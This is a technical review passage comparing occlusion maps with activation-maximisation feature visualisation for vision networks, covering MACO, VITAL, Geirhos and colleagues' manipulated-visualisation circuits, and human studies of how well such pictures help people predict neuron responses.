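A sliding occluder is usually the best starting point for studying one convolutional neuron on a few photographs. It measures how the neuron responds to an actual change in the image, and the few thousand forward passes it needs per photograph are manageable. Repeating the map with a different fill for the patch gives some protection against effects caused by the patch's artificial edges.

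Gradients are more practical than occlusion maps for studying one neuron across thousands of photographs, because each photograph needs only one forward and one backward pass. Integrated gradients is safer than the plain gradient if the neuron may be saturated. The experimenter can then cover the highest-scoring regions in a sample of the photographs and check whether the activation falls.

However, occlusion can take less computation than gradients for mapping many neurons on the same photograph. AlexNet's conv5 layer contains 43,264 neurons, and a gradient map of each one needs its own backward pass. The 5,329 occluded copies on Zhou's grid produce maps for all the neurons in the layer at once.

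If covering single regions has little effect on a strongly active neuron, the evidence is probably redundant, and Shapley values over a few large regions can reveal that redundancy. Finding which regions are sufficient to activate the neuron still requires a search over masks. For a transformer feature, AttnLRP is a reasonable first choice, followed by an insertion test that includes a random insertion order for comparison.

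Deconvolution and guided backpropagation can help show the structure inside a neuron's receptive field. Before using the resulting picture as evidence about a particular neuron, the experimenter should make one for another neuron at the same position. If the two pictures look alike, they do not show how the neurons differ.

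## Comparing occlusion maps with activation maximisation

An occlusion map is made by removing parts of a photograph, whereas activation maximisation starts from random noise and adds whatever makes a neuron respond more strongly. The resulting image, called a feature visualisation, shows a pattern that activates the neuron without being tied to any photograph.

### Synthesising an image from noise

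The method looks for the image

x* = arg max a(x),

meaning the input x at which the activation a is highest. No formula gives this image for a deep network, so the experimenter searches for it by gradient ascent. The network's weights stay fixed, and the pixels change a little at each step:

x ← x + η × (gradient of a with respect to x),

where η is the step size. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, run 1,000 such steps, and most of the images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560. The search may stop at a local maximum, so starting from different noise can lead to a different picture.

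The edge filter from the first section, with weights 1 and −1, is small enough to work through by hand. Its gradient is always 1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right. The table uses a step size of 0.2 and keeps pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

| Step | Left pixel | Right pixel | Activation before ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
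| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After three steps, the search has produced the white-to-black edge that the filter detects. Like a mask search, it had to use the neuron's value before ReLU, because the gradient after ReLU would have been 0 from the start.

Activation maximisation can target a single neuron or the mean activation of a whole channel. Maximising a single neuron changes only the pixels inside its theoretical receptive field. When the target is a channel's mean, the image often repeats the same pattern throughout, because every position contributes to the mean. To visualise a class, researchers usually maximise the class score before the network converts its scores to probabilities, because a probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall.

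### Suppressing the noise

In a deep network, plain gradient ascent usually produces fine, meaningless texture that still activates the neuron strongly. The stride is part of the cause. If a layer has kernels three pixels wide with equal weights and a stride of 2, three neighbouring windows cover a row of seven pixels 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1 times. The gradient of the layer's total activation follows the same pattern, so each step brightens the third and fifth pixels twice as much as the others. The resulting stripes come from the stride, not from anything the filter detects. The texture also resembles the adversarial patterns that Fong and Vedaldi had to suppress in their masks. Olah and his co-authors say in *Feature Visualization* that they do not fully understand why it forms.

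Most remedies replace the objective with

a(x) − λ × R(x),

where R is a penalty for unnatural images and λ is its weight, or they constrain the search in some other way. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels removes fine texture but also weakens real edges. Shifting, rotating and scaling the image at random before each step favours patterns that still activate the neuron after small changes. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels and then again by up to 8, and rotates and scales it by up to 5 degrees and 5%. A generative model trained on photographs gives the most realistic pictures, but then it is hard to tell which details came from the neuron and which from the generative model.

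*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) describes images synthesised for features of a convolutional network, with a penalty on pixel values that promotes dark backgrounds. A dark background in one of these images is therefore not evidence that the feature responds more strongly to darkness.

Olah and his co-authors took another approach, in which the search adjusts waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Low-frequency waves form broad areas, and high-frequency waves form fine detail. Olah's team scaled the waves so that broad areas change faster than fine detail, though fine detail can still build up if the gradient keeps pointing towards it. They could not tell whether this Fourier parameterisation only speeds up the search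 or also leads it to different images.

### Fixing the magnitudes: MACO

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the Fourier recipe fails on newer networks. Visualisations for a vision transformer, averaged over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, contained much more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Older networks such as VGG did not have this problem.

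Their method, MACO, sets the magnitude of every wave to its average over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r × e^(iφ)).

Here r stands for the fixed magnitudes, φ for the phases and F⁻¹ for the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the waves back into pixels. Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitudes because people recognise objects mainly by phase. This constraint halves the number of values to optimise and removes the penalty weight λ. They also needed only 256 steps and two random changes to the image at each step, cropping and added noise.

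A comparison of MACO with the Fourier recipe used images synthesised for 500 classes and tested them on six other classifiers. When the images were made for a ResNet, the classifiers labelled 82% to 97% of MACO's images correctly, depending on the classifier, against 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. For a vision transformer, the ranges were 48% to 84% for MACO and 25% to 62% for the Fourier recipe. People who saw MACO's images also predicted the networks' responses better than people who saw the Fourier ones.

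However, the more realistic images activated the unit less. When Fel and colleagues left out the random crops and noise, the class score rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the images became less like real photographs. Their FID, a distance between the statistics of synthesised and real images, rose from 208 to 325. Fel and colleagues also note that revealing a spurious feature may require an image that departs from the natural spectrum, which MACO does not allow.

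### Matching real features: VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further and replaces maximising the activation with matching distributions. It adjusts the synthesised image until the channels in several layers have about the same distribution of values as they do on reference images. For a hidden neuron, the reference images are the image patches that activate it most.

VITAL compares two distributions by sorting the values in each and taking the mean squared difference between the sorted lists. Suppose a channel has the values 0, 9, 1, 0 at four positions in a reference image, so the pattern appears once. An image with three copies might give 9, 0, 9, 9. The sorted lists are 0, 0, 1, 9 and 0, 9, 9, 9, and the difference is (0 + 81 + 64 + 0)/4 = 36.25. An image with one copy, giving 0, 0, 9, 0, has a difference of only 0.25. The measure therefore discourages the repetition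 that activation maximisation tends to produce, and it doesn't matter where the single copy appears.

A neuron that detects beaks may have grass in all its top patches, and matching every channel would put grass in the generated image too. VITAL therefore uses layer-wise relevance propagation to give each activation a relevance score, which is low for channels that do not contribute to the chosen neuron, and multiplies the activation by that score.

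Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, the model that matches images with text, to classify the class visualisations. The table gives the share of images for which CLIP's top prediction was correct. The last column is for real photographs that the network itself had classified correctly.

| Network | Fourier | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
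| DenseNet121 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

The networks' own classifications gave a similar ranking. ResNet50 assigned the intended class to 99.9% of VITAL's images, 29.4% of MACO's and 21.3% of the Fourier images. DeepInversion, an older method that also uses feature statistics, reached 100% on ResNet50, but CLIP recognised only 29.9% of its images. A network's confidence in an image is therefore weak evidence that people or other networks can recognise it.

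Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate how well class images fitted a given word, and how well images of hidden neurons matched the photographs that activate those neurons most. In both tasks, VITAL received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 as the other methods. Participants then described class images in their own words. The median similarity between their descriptions and the correct class was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. VITAL's worst 5% of images scored about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the other methods.

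Only one of these tasks concerned hidden neurons, and it favours VITAL because the method copies the statistics of the top patches, so its images ought to resemble them. This makes the images easier to understand, but it also makes them partly dependent on a dataset again, which activation maximisation was meant to avoid. If the relevance scores fail to remove the grass, it will appear in the visualisation of a beak detector.

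Synthesis and occlusion take comparable amounts of computation. VITAL takes two to three minutes for a hidden neuron and about 40 seconds for a class, while MACO takes under half a minute. Each of the 2,560 steps in *Feature Visualization* needs a forward and a backward pass, and Zhou's occlusion grid needs 5,329 forward passes for each photograph.

### The same neuron seen both ways

A hypothetical neuron responds to a dark disc inside a light ring. The images that activate it most are all portraits, because the dataset contains many faces and eyes have this pattern. A sliding occluder lowers the activation when it covers an eye and has almost no effect on the rest of the image, which correctly rules out the mouth and hair. But every eye in these images belongs to a face, so the occlusion map cannot show whether the neuron would respond to a similar disc elsewhere, and most people would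 call the neuron an eye detector.

For a neuron that responds to eyes, activation maximisation might produce a disc and a ring with no face around them, which would suggest that a button would also activate the neuron. But it might equally produce a dozen nested purple rings, a pattern that no photograph contains. The picture alone can't show how the neuron's response to those rings relates to its response to eyes.

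Defenders of activation maximisation emphasise that it does not rely on images from a dataset, which helps to separate what causes an activation from what usually appears alongside it. Olah and his co-authors also value the method's flexibility, since an experimenter can use it to find out how an image would have to change for a second neuron to respond as well.

One of their examples shows both the strength and the danger of the method. The visualisation of a channel in GoogLeNet has eyes and downward curves, so a viewer might conclude that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and his co-authors then synthesised several images at once and rewarded them for differing from one another. Some of these had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which left the texture of fur as the common element. Real photographs broadly confirmed this, and among them was a spoon with a colour and texture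 similar to dog fur. (The reward for diversity has a side effect of its own. It can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.)

The argument for occlusion is that it measures the response to an input the network might actually receive. It can show whether the network used a pattern in a particular photograph, and Achtibat and colleagues objected that a synthesised image cannot show this. Fel and colleagues treat the two kinds of evidence as complementary.

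Activation maximisation sometimes produces no recognisable image to compare with an occlusion map. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes a feature in a diffusion model, which generates an image over many steps. The feature was most active at three stages. For two of them, activation maximisation produced clear human figures from different starting noise, and the real examples that activated the feature also contained human figures. For the third, it produced only plain images. An experimenter who looked only at that stage would have found no recognisable meaning in the feature.

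### A compromise between top images and synthesis

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) criticise both top images and activation maximisation. If an experimenter keeps every image above a chosen activation, most of them lie just above the threshold, and a small change to the threshold can replace many of them. Keeping only the very highest leaves a few extreme photographs to represent everything the unit does. Activation maximisation is more extreme still, because it looks for a single input that maximises the activation, and that input may be very unlike an ordinary image.

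They propose keeping all natural images but making those that activate the unit more likely:

q(x) = p(x) × exp(β × a(x)) / Z,

where p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, β sets how strongly activation counts, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 90% of images are walls with an activation of 0 and 10% are furry animals with an activation of 2. With β = 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the share of furry animals rises from 10% to 45%. Raising β increases it smoothly, without a cut-off. To draw images from this distribution, Zhou, Luo and colleagues guide a diffusion model with the gradient of the activation.

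Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested their method on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, comparing its images with MACO images that produced similar activation. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images shared a meaning, from 1 to 4. The average was 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO. Two AI models also rated the new method higher. These ratings measure how clear the theme is, not whether it is correct, and a diffusion model can make almost any theme look clear. The researchers themselves warn that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

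### A circuit that displays arbitrary pictures

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a unit's visualisation can misrepresent how the unit responds to photographs. They first altered the classifier Inception-V1, using two units from its last layer, one for feathers and one for doughnuts, to build a new unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a doughnut when visualised.

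The key component is a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for noise or a synthesised image. This is an easy distinction, because activation maximisation starts from noise and its images look unnatural at every step. With a large constant k, the circuit amounts to

B = max(0, D − k × E)

C = max(0, F − k × (1 − E))

A = B + C.

The table uses k = 100 and invented activations.

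| Input | E | D | F | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

For noise, A equals D, so gradient ascent on A draws a doughnut. For photographs, A equals F and ignores doughnuts completely.

Geirhos and colleagues copied the circuit for every unit in the last layer. This let them rearrange the units' visualisations in any order, or make them show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.146% to 68.744%, and its top-5 accuracy from 88.858% to 88.330%. These small losses came from errors by the classifier E, which was right 99.49% of the time.

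Geirhos and colleagues also found a way to manipulate visualisations without a classifier. Synthesised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do, so they added units to a ResNet-50 with biases so negative that the units stayed at zero for every training image and became active only during visualisation. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

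Both experiments show that a visualisation can be unrelated to what a unit does on photographs, so an inspector cannot rely on visualisations to check a network that someone else has trained. The experiments do not show that ordinary training creates such circuits. Someone had to build them, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that this may rarely happen in practice.

### Unaltered networks process the pictures differently

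Geirhos and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in the unaltered Inception-V1. If the visualisation of the "cat" unit shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce, and rescaled it so that, on average, two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. For example, if two cats correlate at 0.6 and a cat and an aeroplane at 0.2, a visualisation that correlates with cats at 0.3 scores (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.25.

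The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where the visualisation of a class resembled photographs of that class about as little as photographs of unrelated classes do. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Some difference in the early layers is expected, since a visualisation can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. A difference in the middle layers is harder to justify, because those layers are supposed to detect parts such as paws and wings. The high similarity near the end of the network does not show that the network reached those activations in the same way.

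Geirhos and colleagues tested one network, one method (the recipe in *Feature Visualization*) and units in the last layer, which they chose because each of its units has a known class. We cannot infer from the result how MACO or VITAL would score, or how well visualisations of neurons in middle layers would do. VITAL might do better because it directly matches activations in earlier layers, but this matching would also make the comparison less independent.

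### Why a maximum is not enough

Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether a better method could solve the problem. They concluded that no method based on maximally activating images can offer a guarantee, because a function's highest and lowest points do not determine its other values.

Two invented neurons illustrate this. Let x be the visibility of a pattern, from 0 (absent) to 1 (perfectly clear). Each neuron's activation changes linearly between the values in the table, and a small ReLU network can compute such a function.

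| Visibility of the pattern | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive neuron | 0 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Selective neuron | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1 |

Both neurons have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so activation maximisation gives the same picture for both. But when the pattern is half visible, one neuron is almost fully active and the other is almost silent.

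Someone who knows a unit's lowest and highest activations, and the inputs that produce them, can guess its activation on any input to within half the range by always choosing the midpoint. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of interpreting the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is another unit with the same extremes on which the rule errs by at least half the range. The theorem holds even if we know that the function is a neural network, that it was trained in the usual way, or that it only rises with its inputs.

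A second theorem covers an easier question, whether the activation for a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing the extremes does not guarantee a correct answer to this question either. Guarantees exist only for very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line with a single input. If we also know that the activation changes slowly enough from one image to the next, we can answer the easier question but still cannot predict the exact value.

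These results are about the worst case. Units in the networks people actually train may behave more regularly than the theorem allows for, so visualisations of them may still be useful. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, for instance, people who had seen visualisations chose correctly between two occlusions about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Still, the theorems show that a convincing picture is not enough to establish how a unit behaves on other images.

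Geirhos and colleagues still recommend visualisations for exploring what a unit might do, but not for confirming it, and always together with other evidence such as real images.

### Whether occlusion has the same problems

Occlusion gives more information about a neuron's response function than the function's highest and lowest values do. A single measurement can distinguish two neurons that activation maximisation cannot tell apart. If the experimenter fades a clear pattern in a photograph to half its visibility, the sensitive neuron's response drops from 1 to 0.94 and the selective neuron's drops from 1 to 0.06.

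However, all of these measurements use images close to the chosen photographs. The patch is small, so every occluded copy of a portrait is still a portrait. Two neurons could give identical maps on ten portraits and behave differently on every picture of a street. The logic of the theorem applies here too, since no limited set of measurements can determine an unrestricted function everywhere else. The methods differ in practice because a drop in activation describes a particular photograph, whereas people tend to read an image produced by activation maximisation as a summary of everything the neuron does.

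An occluded photograph is also a partly unnatural input, as the experiments with different fills showed. Geirhos and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison can help check how serious this is. If a photograph with a small patch occluded still activates the earlier layers much as other photographs of its class do, the network is probably processing it normally.

The circuit that turned feathers into doughnuts would probably not distort an occlusion map made with a small occluder, because its classifier would classify most of the covered images as photographs. Covering the feathers would lower the activation, so the map would correctly mark them. But this holds only if the circuit's builder did not expect the test. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which researchers altered a network's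 attribution maps without reducing its accuracy.

The choice of photographs is a weaker point of occlusion mapping. Nanfack and colleagues retrained AlexNet slightly so that different photographs became the top images of its units. This replaced all the original top images they show for conv5 and lowered the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, to 56.2%. Occluding the new top images would give accurate maps, but of unrepresentative photographs.

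A neuron's top images can be unrepresentative even if nobody has tampered with the network. Nanfack and colleagues note that taking a maximum always discards information about how a unit behaves. In either case, mapping some photographs that activate the neuron moderately, and some chosen at random from all those that activate it, gives a fuller picture.

### Synthesise first, then occlude

The two methods have different weaknesses, so each can check the other. The experimenter can synthesise several varied images, note what they have in common, and then look for real photographs that contain this pattern, some with its usual surroundings and some without. The experimenter then covers the pattern in each photograph and, for comparison, an area of the same size elsewhere.

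For the neuron whose synthesised image showed a dark disc in a light ring, the invented results might be as follows.

| Photograph | Activation | Pattern covered | Other area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait with open eyes | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Portrait with closed eyes | 1 | – | – |
| Dark button on a white shirt | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Car wheel with a light hub | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The closed eyes show that a face alone is not enough to activate the neuron, and the button shows that the neuron can respond when there is no face. The wheel, whose light and dark areas are reversed, shows that the neuron does not respond to every circle. Occluding the portraits alone could not have revealed the last two facts, and without the synthesised image the experimenter might not have thought to look for a button.

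If the button had left the neuron inactive, the synthesised image would have been misleading, or at least incomplete. Writing down the prediction before looking at the activations is important because it is easy to reinterpret a strange picture to fit whatever the photographs show.

Several recent systems combine evidence in a similar way. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that studies image classifiers. The agent can retrieve the 15 ImageNet photographs that score highest for a class and edit images to test an idea about what the classifier relies on. In the sparse-feature experiments in *From Activation to Intervention* (November 2026), a language model received the top images with their active regions marked, images with low activation, and reconstructions with the feature weakened and strengthened. It was instructed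 to name a property that distinguishes the top images from the others and that both the marked regions and the reconstructions support.

Attribution can also come before synthesis. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses integrated gradients to find the six units that contributed most to a classifier's prediction for one photograph, then uses MACO to synthesise an image that activates all six. For one photograph of a cat among cushions, this method led to the explanation "whisker spots", while an older method gave "cushions".

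They also checked whether the classifier still gave its original answer when shown the synthesised images. With ResNet-50, it did for 92% of them. With a vision transformer, it did for only 11% of images made using the network's own units, but for 99% of those made using features from a sparse autoencoder. The quality of a synthesised image can thus depend heavily on which units the experimenter visualises. Even the 99% result does not confirm the explanation, because the classifier might give the same answer for a reason that no viewer would notice in the image.

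Activation maximisation can also generate the pixels that fill an occluded region. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) uses the same kind of search, in Fourier space, to find replacement pixels that remove information while staying close to natural images.

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, trained a model based on Inception V3 to predict brain activity from images, then synthesised images to maximise the predicted response of each of five visual regions. They showed these images to two people in a brain scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to those made for other regions, but the difference was statistically significant in only three regions for one person and one region for the other.

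That study tested the model's prediction independently, in the brain. In a neural network, measuring a neuron's response to its own synthesised image is not an independent test, because the search has already made that response high. An independent test has to use photographs that were not used in the search.

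## Testing whether people can predict a neuron's response

If a picture conveys what drives a unit, someone who has studied it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to an image they have not seen. Researchers can test this by showing people the picture, asking them to predict the unit's response to new or altered images, and counting the correct answers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as

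utility = P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it).

The second term is needed because people often guess correctly without an explanation. If they are right 67% of the time with a picture and 60% without one, the picture adds 7 percentage points. Comparing 67% with the 50% expected from random guessing would overstate the gain as 17 points.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on hidden layers. They measured the mean activation of individual channels in Inception V1. For each channel, a participant saw nine reference images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The references were either photographs or images synthesised with the method in *Feature Visualization*. The participant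 also saw two new photographs, one that activates the channel strongly and one weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one.

The ten participants in the first experiment were right 92 ± 2% of the time with photographs as references and 82 ± 4% with synthesised images. The ± figures are two standard errors. With no references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average.

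A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number and type of references.

| References shown | Photographs | Synthesised images |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |

People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than laypeople. Channels that the researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were only slightly easier to predict than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a later replication, 260 crowd workers were 84 ± 3% accurate with photographs and 65 ± 3% accurate with synthesised images. Participants were more accurate with photographs every time, but their accuracy with synthesised images ranged from 65% to 82% under much the same conditions.

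Photographs have an advantage in this task because the test images are photographs too. A participant can match one dog picture to another without knowing whether the channel responds to fur, snouts or grass. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to show how a unit behaves on natural images. That is a fair defence of top images as a practical tool, but a correct match doesn't show that the participant has found what activates the channel.

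Participants can also succeed by elimination. If the weakly activating references show corn and so does one of the test photographs, the other photograph is probably the answer. Three of Borowski's participants said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured the effect by replacing the top images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to. People should then have been guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32. In an earlier study with normal references, people were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Those scores are 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and 27 points above it for the transformer, so by this measure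 the transformer ranks higher.

Geirhos and colleagues also point out that Borowski's task paired an image with an extremely high activation with one with an extremely low activation, which is easier than judging images chosen at random. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how much this matters for two versions of ResNet-50. They kept the same references but took the test photographs from less extreme parts of each unit's range, starting at the 99th percentile. Even at this first step, accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthesised images. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of images do, so people understood only a small part of the unit's behaviour.

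### Choosing between two occlusions

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues used occlusion as the test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) because matching whole photographs cannot show whether people know which part of an image matters. They argued that a person who understands what causes a neuron's response should be able to predict the effect of an intervention, such as hiding a dog's head.

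The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of Inception V1 and covered part of it with a 90×90-pixel square, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. They tried every position for the square and kept the two that gave the lowest and highest activation. Participants saw both versions and chose the one they thought activated the channel more. The two positions are the extremes of an occlusion map, so the researchers had in effect computed a map for every test photograph and used it to score the answers, without showing it to participants.

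The experiment covered 18 channels from nine layers. Each of five groups of 50 crowd workers saw a different type of reference:

- nine synthesised images
- nine top photographs
- five top photographs and four synthesised images
- nine top photographs, blurred except for one square patch
- no references.

The researchers also calculated how well someone would do by following a simple rule that ignores the unit.

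| References or rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 67 ± 4% (68% in the paper's abstract) |
| Photographs, mixed or blurred references | 66 ± 3% to 67 ± 5% |
| No references | 60 ± 3% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63 ± 1% |
| Rule: cover the area with less variation | 63% |

People scored higher with any of the four types of reference than with none, but their scores did not differ significantly between the four types. The utility of synthesised images, as defined above, was 7 or 8 percentage points. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so a lack of effort or expertise doesn't explain the low scores.

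The group with no references beat chance because the photographs themselves contain clues. Covering a patch of empty sky rarely affects a unit much, but covering the main object often does. Three of the researchers produced the figure for the object rule by independently judging which square hid more of the main object. About a third of the trials had no clear main object, and for those the calculation used a random choice. Using the majority vote of the three raised the rule's accuracy from 63% to 70%, higher than any group of participants achieved with references. A person could therefore do as well as these participants without knowing anything about the unit.

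The blurred photographs are the closest the study comes to showing people an occlusion result. For each one, the researchers found the 90×90 square that kept the activation highest when they blurred everything else. This square is a preservation mask with a fixed size and shape. People saw the most important part of each of the nine references marked this way, but did no better than with ordinary photographs.

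That result is discouraging for occlusion maps but not conclusive. A single square can't show that a unit depends on two separate places, or that one part of the square matters far more than the rest. The blur also removes the surroundings that help people recognise what they are looking at. With margins of 3 to 5 points, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

### Differences between units and patches

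Accuracy depended more on the unit than on the type of reference. For most units it was close to chance or just above it, and for a few it was high. One of the easiest units to predict, in the eighth of the nine layers, apparently responds to a yellow and black pattern that is clearly visible in both the references and the test photographs. For one unit in the second layer, people scored clearly below chance, so the pictures or their own assumptions must have led them to choose the wrong place.

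Some trials were harder because the two squares had nearly the same effect. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues measured this with

relative difference = (higher activation − lower activation) / activation without a square.

If the uncovered photograph gives an activation of 10 and the two covered versions give 9 and 3, the relative difference is 0.6. If they give 9 and 8, it is 0.1, and even someone who understands the unit may struggle to choose between the covered versions. Accuracy tended to rise with the relative difference, more strongly for channels from the network's pooling branches than for those from its 3×3 convolutions.

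These differences are small partly because the square's size and shape are fixed. It is 40% as wide as the image and covers 16% of its area, so it usually hides a dog's eye and snout together, and the test can't show whether someone knows which of them matters. Using a channel's mean activation also makes the differences smaller. If a channel responds to stripes and the whole photograph is striped, a square removes about the same share of the response wherever it is placed. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape limit how precisely the test can target the cause of an activation.

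The squares could also have made the photographs unnatural enough to change how the network processes them. To check this, the researchers compared the network's five most probable labels with and without a square, and found at least one label in common for 97.8% of the images. This rules out a general breakdown, but one shared label is a loose criterion, and the check covered the network's output rather than the hidden channels that people were judging.

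### MACO's version of the test

Fel and colleagues used a similar task to evaluate MACO, their method for synthesising more natural-looking images. They analysed answers from 174 people, after excluding 17 others who scored significantly below chance. Each person judged 57 pairs of images, covering 19 classes in each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer). The units came from the output layer, so each one stood for a class, such as broccoli or cowboy boot.

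They first ran a pilot with 42 people, using the same rule for placing the squares as Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues. Even people who saw no references were right 83% of the time. The square that preserved the activation had often landed on the background, so participants only had to choose the picture in which the object was still visible. In the main study, one square still went where it lowered the activation most, but the other now covered a different object or a different part of the same object. This made the choice harder and largely prevented participants from answering just by looking for the visible object.

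People who saw MACO's images did better than people who saw images made with the older Fourier recipe or no references at all. The Fourier images gave no significant benefit over having no references. Fel and colleagues report that, compared with no references, MACO raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.92, or by 0.69 with a mask that fades out the less important parts of the synthesised image. That multiplies the odds by about 2.5 without the mask and 2.0 with it. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without references would be right about 79% of the time with the unmasked images and 75% with the masked ones.

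People did no better with the mask, which comes from gradients averaged during the synthesis, than without it. This is another hint that marking the important regions may not help much. But the mask marks regions of a synthetic picture, which is very different from marking regions of a photograph that the network has processed.

The benefit of MACO's images may not extend to hidden neurons. Someone who recognises broccoli in a synthesised image can predict the neuron's response by looking for broccoli in the photograph. A neuron in a middle layer may respond to a texture or curve that most people have no word for. Scores were also lower for the vision transformer than for the two convolutional networks, so a visualisation method that helps people with one network may not help them with another.

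### Larger and automated studies

Human tests are expensive, so the early ones covered few units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel extended Borowski's task to 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit. In every network, people were right about 80% of the time with photographs as references, and synthesised images helped less. Larger networks and larger training sets did not improve the results, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1). Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000.

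*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) replaced the participants with measures of image similarity. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed the idea into a score for each unit. For each test photograph, they calculate its average similarity to the strongly activating references minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If this difference is d₁ for the correct photograph and d₂ for the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

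p = σ(α × (d₁ − d₂)),

where σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant fitted to a small share of the human data. If both photographs resemble the references equally, p is 0.5. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

The score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual units, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human data allowed. The researchers then used the score to pick, in each of two networks, the 42 untested units with the highest predicted accuracy and the 42 with the lowest. Results from 236 new participants confirmed both predictions. Across more than 70 million units in 835 networks, the score tended to be lower in networks that classify images more accurately.

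The automated score predicts human accuracy almost as well as the noise allows, although it compares how images look and contains no information about which part of a photograph activates the unit. People therefore probably solve most trials by overall resemblance too. This makes choosing between two photographs a weak test of whether someone knows what causes a response. Choosing between two occlusions is a better test, even though the squares used to cover the image are crude.

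### A study that showed people perturbation maps

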